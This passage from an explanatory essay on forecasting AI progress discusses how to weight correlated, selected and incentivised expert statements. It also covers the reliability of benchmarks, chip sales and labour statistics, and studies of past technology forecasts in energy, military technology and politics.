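It is easier to enter a correlated group of experts as a single item. The forecaster averages the group's log-odds contributions and multiplies the result by the effective number, then by κ if there is evidence about calibration. Adding experts one at a time with a fixed λ gives the wrong total, because each new member changes the weight of everyone already in the group. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth showing that experts who lower the group's average correlation can be more valuable than the most accurate experts. If a list is mostly researchers at AI companies, an economist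 who studies automation might therefore add more than another lab employee.

### Selection

Forecasters choose which experts to include, and the most quotable statements are the easiest to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September it had settled five of them, and one had come true. Because the site chose those predictions for being loud, the result can't be used to estimate how often AI experts are wrong. A forecaster who collects commentary from headlines probably makes a similar choice without noticing.

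Quoting experts selectively can distort the evidence even when the group is small. If ten experts' AGI dates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the earliest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations before the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 years, quoting only the earliest date makes the group's forecast look about 15 years earlier than it is.

Selection can also happen before the forecaster gets involved, because people who already find an idea convincing are more likely to specialise in it. In the discussion of Clarke's post, Emrik notes that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. People who study the arrival of AGI may be selected in the same way. Geoffrey Miller describes the opposite danger in another comment: people worried about AI safety may dismiss a sceptic such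 as Gary Marcus and even become more confident that AGI is near because he doubts it. But a statement that carries no information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no reason to change a forecast.

Broader samples of experts can give quite different forecasts from the experts people usually hear. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that the median expert in surveys of AI researchers gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those surveys date from 2023 or earlier and are too old to use as current forecasts, but their timelines were much longer than the ones circulating at the time.

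A forecaster can prevent much of this by listing experts before reading their views, then checking everyone on the list at regular intervals. People who have said nothing new should stay on the list, since otherwise only those who changed their minds would have any influence. The list should include people outside the AI industry and known sceptics. A survey with a published sampling method is better still, although it can be skewed by people who don't answer.

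### Incentive

Lab leaders have to raise money, and critics have audiences that expect criticism. Either pressure can lead people to say things in public that differ from what they believe. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters in AI. Three of the four misses in AI Forecast Ledger came from the company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all expected too much of AI by 2025. They could have been promoting their companies, but ordinary overconfidence would also explain the misses, and the site grades results without examining motives. The fourth miss came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years.

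A published date can differ from a belief for reasons other than money. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, used Daniel Kokotajlo's median from when the writing began. According to comments on *Broad timelines*, his median had moved to 2028 by publication, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. A co-author explains that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that the other authors still found 2027 plausible. The co-author may also have given some weight to warning people that events could move quickly, but is not sure this affected the decision. Entering 2027 as the authors' shared median would make them look more bullish than they were.

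If the size and direction of a bias are known, shifting the forecasts to correct for it works better than damping them, because damping also reduces the weight of honest forecasts from the same people. Bright Line Watch, for example, shifts forecasts to correct for pessimism.

### What is left for the damping factor

Sorting can remove most repeats, and a fixed list can remove much of the selection effect. λ should not be used to correct for either. The number of repeats depends on how much coverage a story gets, so if λ had to correct for them, it would need to change with every news cycle.

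Shared error and incentives are harder to remove. The effective-number formula corrects for shared error only if ρ is known, and for AI, ρ is a guess. A forecaster can lower the likelihood ratio of a particular statement to account for incentives, but will rarely know them all. λ can reasonably cover what remains, along with any overconfidence among the experts.

Very little damping may be needed after sorting. A forecaster whose careful sorting leaves one well-calibrated, independent expert has no reason to damp. If that expert is habitually too cautious, κ is above 1 and the formula amplifies the expert's opinion. A forecaster who skips the sorting may need heavy damping to avoid absurd confidence, and will then lose most of the information in the few informative statements.

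### Checklist for entering a statement

1. Split the text into separate claims and decide which of the four kinds each one is.
2. Trace each claim to its origin. If it only restates data, enter the data once and leave out the claim.
3. Check whether the speaker was on the list before making the statement. If not, find out what the people on the list think before counting it.
4. Ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the scenario were false, given everything already counted. Set the likelihood ratio accordingly.
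5. Put the statement in a group with others that rely on the same sources or people, and enter the group once using its effective number.
6. Write down which doubts the likelihood ratio and the effective number already cover, and use λ only for the rest.

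## How far benchmarks, compute purchases and labour statistics can be trusted

A forecaster who damps expert opinion but not data assumes that the data deserve more trust, which isn't always true. A benchmark score can mislead as badly as an overconfident researcher if the test questions leaked into the model's training data, and an employment count can be accurate without showing whether AI affected it. The forecaster should account for these problems when estimating the likelihood ratio, then apply that ratio without damping it.

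The correction depends on what is being forecast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters how fast AI would improve by 2030, and separately what the economy would look like after slow, moderate or rapid progress. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different economic effects from the same AI progress. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected annual growth of only 3.5%.

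So evidence of fast progress may change economic forecasts only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives a large economic effect a 20% chance in the fast scenario and a 5% chance in the slower one. When the benchmark jump from the opening example raises the probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 46%, the probability of a large economic effect rises only from 9.5% to 11.9%.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

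A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score close to the highest achievable mark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in Python, was getting close to saturation by the end of 2025, when the top score was 80.9%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, which would put the practical ceiling between 90% and 95%. Together, the models that Epoch AI tested had solved 87% of the problems.

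When benchmark scores are near the maximum, different scenarios predict almost the same score. Suppose the fast scenario predicts a best score of 88% next year and the slower one 86%, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 4 points. A score of 88% would then favour the fast scenario by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. On a harder test, the predictions might be 60% and 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score of 60% would favour the fast scenario by a ratio of about 7.4. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had this kind of room to rise in 2025, when the top score went from 2% to 40.7%.

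It makes sense to give a saturated benchmark little weight, even if its questions are good. Replacing it with a harder one makes progress measurable again but breaks the trend, because a 40% score on the new test can't be compared directly with 88% on the old one.

### Leaks, tuning and missing scores

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its problems come from public software projects, whose fixes are usually public too. Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. Epoch AI notes that many labs do this for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. A tuned model really can solve the problems, but it may not have improved as much at other work.

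A forecaster can include this doubt in the arithmetic. In the opening example, the benchmark jump had a 60% chance in the fast scenario and a 30% chance in the slower one. Let c be the chance that a leak or narrow tuning would have produced the jump in either scenario. The likelihood ratio becomes

(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.3)

| Chance of a leak or narrow tuning | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 30% | Share of original log-odds contribution |
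|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.73 | 43% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 1.55 | 40% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 35% | 0.30 |

At 50%, the benchmark needs a heavier discount than expert opinion, which AI2050's scores imply should be discounted by about half. A forecaster who halves the experts' contribution but takes every benchmark score at face value may be giving the experts too little weight relative to the data.

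Other errors make models look weaker than they are, because a published record is often only the best score reported so far. The top reported score on RE-Bench at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. Gemini 3 Pro achieved it on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. Epoch AI also later raised its published year-end figure for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

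Several benchmarks can also provide overlapping evidence. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld were quite correlated with scores on three tests of coding, AI research and cybersecurity, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. Under the formula for the effective number of experts, five benchmarks whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2 independent benchmarks.

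### From test scores to useful work

Benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real jobs. Epoch AI describes the tasks in RE-Bench as "clean", with good feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Some forecasters expect scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. People who expect AGI soon also expect high scores, so a high score is little evidence for one view over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

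*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the gap between tasks and results in software development. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with current non-adopters would have been less reliable, because some non-adopters probably use AI privately.

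The study covers tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who used all three, activity rose by these multiples:

| Measure | Multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
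| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. AI's effect on programming would look transformative to someone counting lines of code but moderate to someone counting releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. For a single stage where code and human effort have equal shares and human effort stays the same, this elasticity gives

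output = (½ × x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where x is the multiple of work arriving from the previous stage. The equal shares are only for illustration. If x is 2.8, output rises by 24%. If x is 10, it rises by 26%, and no amount of additional code can raise it further.

If AI became good enough to take over the reviewing, releases could rise sharply after years of slow growth. A small effect on output today, such as the 30%, is therefore only weak evidence against a large one later.

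Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them; the data don't show which.

The study measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, which could bias the comparison. However, adopters and the developers they were matched with had similar trends beforehand, and the researchers checked their method by applying it to non-AI tools. Demirer and colleagues cite conflicting results from other studies. In one randomised trial, AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while two other studies found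 gains of 35 to 40%.

Usage figures are a poor measure of productivity. The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* describes a study which found that the share of new US code relying on AI rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025. The least experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A forecaster who treated the 29% as a productivity gain would therefore be including AI use by many programmers who gained little from it.

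### Compute purchases are partly opinions

Sales of AI chips are among the most exact figures available. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Data-centre sales made up about 93% of that, roughly $108 billion.

Chip revenue depends on price as well as quantity, so it measures computing power only indirectly. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, which leaves a lot of room for prices to change without any change in the number of chips sold. Revenue can also understate growth in computing power, because better chips provide more of it for the same spending. A forecaster interested in AI capabilities should convert spending into computing power where possible, and allow for the time it takes to install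 the chips and train models on them.

Buyers order chips because they expect to need them, so a large order is partly a forecast, often by the same leaders whose public statements a forecaster would damp. A forecaster who halves the weight of a lab leader's prediction but gives the lab's chip order full weight is still counting most of that leader's opinion, but treating it as hard data.

Suppose the large buyers are 80% likely to expect fast progress in the fast scenario and 60% likely to expect it in the slower one. Suppose also that chip sales double 80% of the time when buyers expect fast progress and 20% of the time when they don't. The chance of sales doubling is then 68% in the fast scenario and 56% in the slower one, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Knowing directly that the buyers expect fast progress would give a ratio of only 1.33, so their purchases can't be better evidence than their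 opinion.

A compute purchase is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post because the buyer loses money if the forecast is wrong, but a sincere buyer can still be mistaken. Some companies may also buy chips mainly because they fear falling behind competitors, which they would do in either scenario. If buyers are reacting to benchmark results that the forecaster has already counted, treating the purchase as separate evidence counts some of those results twice.

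The chips also allow larger training runs and more experiments, regardless of anyone's opinion. This part of the evidence deserves full weight, but only to the extent that forecasters had not already expected it.

#### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion, although no money has come from outside the two companies. Anyone who reads that revenue as independent evidence of demand will overestimate demand.

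The deal counts almost fully as an increase in computing power, because the lab has the chips whoever paid for them. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is useful enough to pay for itself. The deal also makes future spending more fragile, because a fall in the chipmaker's share price could leave the chipmaker less able to invest and its customers less able to buy.

Revenue from AI users is better evidence of how useful AI is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice what the median forecaster in an AI Digest survey had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion a year earlier. This is evidence that customers are paying for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it. A company that pays for a coding agent may be getting many more commits but only a few more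 releases.

### Labour statistics are slow and get revised

The monthly US employment figures come from a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies. The survey misses some job losses at firms that close and some gains at new ones, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics later corrects the figures with records from unemployment insurance, which covers nearly all workers. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, lists the last three annual corrections:

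- 598,000 fewer jobs for the year to March 2024
- 898,000 fewer for the year to March 2025
- 79,000 fewer for the year to March 2026, a preliminary figure

The second correction is equivalent to about 75,000 jobs a month. For comparison, Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that finance, information, and professional and business services gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost 19,000 a month, a change of 68,000. The corrections cover the whole economy, so they don't cancel this change, but they are a good reason not to read much into a few months of data.

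The corrections also take a long time. In late August 2026 the survey data ran to July, but the insurance records ran only to December 2025, as Berger (2026) explains in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*. The correction for the year to March 2026 will enter the official figures in February 2027, when the earliest months it affects will be almost two years old.

Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour data can also miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. If AI creates jobs that official categories don't capture while reducing the number of older ones, the losses may be easier to see than the gains.

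### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main estimate, as reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Actual employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend.

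Only the first of these numbers is hard data. The second depends on judgement because it extends an old trend into a period with a pandemic and higher interest rates. If projected employment were 1% lower, the gap would shrink by about 330,000 jobs, or 22%. A different baseline can also widen the gap. If the sectors in the Axios article had kept adding 49,000 jobs a month after April 2023, they would have had about 2.5 million more jobs by May 2026 than they did.

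The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Axios adds that some companies may have cut costs because they expected gains from AI. AI would in a sense have caused those job losses, but they would reflect what managers expect it to do, much as chip orders reflect what buyers expect.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare groups of workers instead of extending a trend. They used payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, which fits the Burning Glass Institute's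 finding that companies are hiring less rather than laying people off.

The 19% gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the groups were already diverging before generative AI. The pattern is also stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers present the results as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated the effect of AI.

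### Studies that find little effect

Looking at which employers use AI should help to identify the cause. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and journalism. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

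They also found that early-career employment declined in exposed occupations, as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut employment of young workers more than others did. If AI caused the decline, this comparison should have shown a difference, unless AI affected both kinds of workplace similarly.

That exception could be important. A company that doesn't use AI might stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that does. The two groups of workplaces also overlapped in chatbot use. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training.

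The Danish data also end in 2024, before coding agents became common. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of seeing no effect on pay and hours by then was 98% if AI's eventual economic effect is small, and 90% if it is large. The Danish result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 for a large effect. Its precision makes it strong evidence about 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030.

More recent US data are mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026), published the same month, reported data suggesting that graduates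 in computer science and related fields faced a job market as tough as in a major recession.

These findings can all be true. Computer science graduates are a small part of all graduates, so a bad year for them might barely change the overall unemployment rate. Young people who can't find work in exposed occupations may take other jobs, which would lower employment in those occupations without raising unemployment. And a statistically insignificant increase could still be real.

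A forecaster might therefore give the 19% gap for young workers a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a large economic effect, because other causes could explain much of it. Multiplying this by 0.92 for the Danish result, assuming the two are independent, gives 1.38, which would raise a 9.5% probability to 12.6%. Adding the 1.5 million missing jobs as a third item would probably count some of the same hiring slowdown twice.

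### What each kind of data can separate

| | Benchmarks | Compute purchases | Labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days to months, depending on who tests the model | Weeks for revenue, longer before the chips produce new models | About a month for first figures, up to two years for corrections |
| Fast or slow capability growth | Good while scores are well below the ceiling | Moderate, since chips make faster progress possible but don't ensure it | Poor, since hiring also depends on adoption and the wider economy |
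| Large or small economic effect | Poor without evidence on output and use | Weak for chip sales, better for revenue from AI users | Good in principle, but weak until researchers can separate AI from other causes |
| Discount of its own | Allow for leaks and narrow tuning: a 20% chance cuts the log-odds contribution in the example to 63% | Count new computing power in full if it is a surprise, and treat the buyers' expectations as expert commentary | Keep the likelihood ratio near 1 for a few months of data, and lower it for every plausible rival cause |

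## How accurate experts have been about other technologies

Most long-range AI forecasts cannot be checked yet, but many forecasts about solar power, wind farms and weapons can. A few studies compare expert forecasts both with what happened and with a simple extrapolation of past data. These studies are the most useful for deciding whether to damp expert opinion, because damping means relying more on something else, which helps only if the alternative is more accurate.

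### Two rules for extrapolating costs

Studies of technology costs usually compare experts with two rules. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

A forecaster estimates a and w from past data. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a learning rate of 20%, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning, which is that cumulative production measures experience, and experience leads to improvements that reduce cost. In the general form of Moore's law that researchers apply to many technologies, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much anyone produces.

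Suppose a device costs $100, its learning rate is 20%, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. If that pace continues, Wright's law and Moore's law, both fitted to this history, predict a cost of $64 in four years. If cumulative production instead doubles every year, Wright's law predicts $41, while Moore's law still predicts $64.

Wright's law uses more information, but the forecaster must also predict production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules while letting Wright's law use later production figures, and their errors were still highly correlated. Production often grows at a steady rate, which makes the rules nearly equivalent. Both are likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

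One advantage of these rules is that their typical error can be measured on past data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. They tested this model on 53 technologies by hindcasting, or forecasting from the data up to a past date and comparing the forecasts with later data. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and time spans followed the same distribution.

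In the simplest version, the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster has m years of data. A forecast τ years ahead then has an error variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error the further ahead one forecasts. If K is 0.1 and there are 20 years of data, a 90% range for a ten-year forecast runs from about half to about twice the best estimate. For a twenty-year forecast, the range extends by a factor of 2.8 in each direction.

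Real forecasts also have wide ranges. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. It estimated 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Extrapolation still requires judgement. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, defensible versions of Wright's law gave materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate. The versions differed, for example, in whether experience in one region was assumed to lower costs in another.

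### Energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied six energy technologies with both observed costs and expert elicitations, which are structured surveys asking specialists for estimates and ranges. They took forecasts starting from various past years, both from the elicitations and from four methods that used either Wright's or Moore's law, and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

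The models did better overall. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers.

But both methods were too pessimistic. Their median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector more than the experts expected or the past data reflected.

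Six technologies are a small sample, and their costs depend on many of the same policies and markets. If their forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the six would count as about 1.7 independent tests under the effective-number formula. The forecasts covered ten years at most. CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. The study could only include technologies with a cost history, and experts are often the only source of forecasts for technologies without one.

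*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that find many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

#### Wind power, five years later

Forecasts of wind energy costs show what can happen when a trend breaks. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts. They gave low, median and high estimates of future costs, with a 10% chance that costs would fall below the low estimate. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) checked the first five years of these forecasts.

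The cost of electricity fell by 28 to 36% for onshore wind and 28 to 49% for offshore wind between 2014 and 2019. Both fell faster than the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted, even in their low-cost estimates. Even if the experts were well calibrated, this would happen one time in ten, so it could be bad luck. Interest rates and steel prices also affect both onshore and offshore costs, so the two results are not independent tests. The experts were told to ignore such economic factors, but allowing for them narrows the onshore gap by only about 5% of the cost.

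Extrapolating past trends would not have predicted wind costs any better. The long-term learning rate for onshore wind was 10 to 20%, and the experts' median forecasts were consistent with it, but the actual rate from 2014 to 2019 was 35 to 46%. Wiser and colleagues conclude that predicting onshore costs from past learning would have been "equally inaccurate". Extrapolation would probably have been worse for offshore wind, because costs rose between 2000 and 2014 and it would have projected a further rise. The experts underestimated how fast offshore costs would fall, but they correctly expected a fall. A forecaster who damped their opinion in favour of the offshore trend would have given less weight to that correct prediction.

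The wind survey also shows why it is risky to guess the direction of a bias from people's interests. The experts were too pessimistic about wind power, even though they had reasons to exaggerate its prospects and the researchers had worried that they would be too optimistic. Correcting for self-interest would have made their forecasts worse.

For offshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to be in a group that the researchers had already identified as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to know about whole systems rather than single components, and about several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts had also given lower cost estimates and expressed more uncertainty. But because costs fell unexpectedly steeply, the people with the lowest estimates were bound to look accurate, and they might not do so well next time.

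When Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020, the new forecasts started from the lower costs but implied an onshore wind learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-term rate. The experts had revised their starting costs much more than their expectations of how fast costs would fall. The researchers acknowledge that five years is a short test for forecasts that extend to 2050.

Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then projected costs using the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped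 with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The researchers already knew how those costs had developed, so this is a weaker test than a real forecast. Still, it suggests that experts can understand a technology well but be poor at using that understanding to estimate its cost.

### Whether and when inventions arrive

Many older forecasts concern whether something will exist by a certain date. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of such forecasts and found that only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative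 methods are best at predicting when. The forecasts from each method covered different events, though, so the experts may simply have chosen likelier ones.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39% of Fye and colleagues' forecasts succeeded over spans of up to ten years, but only 14% over longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the timing error was no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, so one made in 1980 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1994 and 2006. The timing errors were large, but events were as likely to come later than predicted as earlier.

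#### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale, and about 45% passed. Satellite broadcasts to people's homes were among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

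Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field reached 50%. Albright attributes this to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967. Forecasters could do well by extending those trends. The list has no contemporary baseline, so nobody can say how much the forecasters' expertise added.

The forecasts in *The Year 2000* also seem to have been badly overconfident. The book says its authors would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these hundred innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of "less likely" innovations. Those were given odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or about 17%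 to 83%, so the first hundred should have had probabilities above 83%.

Moderate damping would not have fixed this. Suppose someone with a 50% prior had raised the probability of each innovation to 92% because of the forecast. Halving the forecast's contribution in log-odds would have lowered that to 77%, still far above the 45% of innovations that came true.

#### Military technology

Military forecasters of the 1990s did much better. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about ground warfare, almost all for 2020, from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how fully each had come true, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. The 38 predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. Predictions about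 weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50.

Kott and Perconti made the predictions easier to fulfil by leaving out vague statements and by counting a technology as available if any country had a tested system, even if no army had adopted it. They also made the predictions harder to fulfil by removing caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", and by having the scientists give their ratings at least two years before 2020.

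Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 does not contradict Fye and colleagues' 14% success rate, because the two studies judged forecasts by very different standards. If someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the technology arrived 15 years early and they allow an error of only seven and a half.

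Kott and Perconti also describe a study of mental health care in which experts had judged in 1981 whether each of 18 scenarios would happen within 30 years. They were right about 13, or 72%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the experts probably had some skill, though it doesn't take much skill to do better than chance.

#### Technologies that nobody predicted

A list of predictions can look accurate while missing the most important developments. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies their forecasters missed, and call this a profound limitation. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked for such misses in MIT's *Technology Review*, whose editors consult experts to choose "breakthrough technologies". Of the 40 choices from 2001 to 2005, seven were too vague to assess, and only four had annual sales above $10 billion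 by about 2015. Funk found eight technologies above that level that the magazine had never chosen, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing.

Funk picked the eight after they had succeeded, and the list is incomplete. Sales are also a debatable measure of a breakthrough, and the result depends on when they are measured. The magazine's 2001 choices included natural language processing, the field that later produced today's language models. It did not count as a success because its market in 2015 was only $1 billion to $5 billion.

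*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser's review for a grant-making organisation, explains why it is hard to learn much from studies of long-range forecasts. Most of the forecasts are vague and have no stated probabilities, and there is usually no simple baseline to compare them with. If forecasters gave no probabilities, a hit rate of 76% could mean that they were too confident or too cautious.

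### Political experts and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a study of political and economic forecasts that ran for almost 20 years and was published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock could compare the experts' accuracy with that of random guesses and statistical rules on the same questions.

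Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts did worse than simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue, and far worse than statistical models that used past values of several variables. Knowing more about a subject raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. But *Long range subjective probability*, a later working paper on the same data, points out that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The main finding was that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office.

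These results only partly apply to technology. AGI has no earlier cases from which to calculate a base rate, while elections and changes of leader happen often enough to provide one. Where there is good data on a technology, its trends may be easier to predict than politics. Muehlhauser points out that control of parliament changes regularly in established democracies and is hard to predict even one or two elections ahead. He contrasts this with his own organisation's grant-making, some of which relies on stable long-run trends continuing. Tetlock's experts also worked alone, and few are likely to have had any training in calibration.

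Expertise can matter more over long periods. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear proliferation is probably more like AI than border changes are, because it depends partly on technical programmes that specialists understand better.

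### Bias, overconfidence and noise

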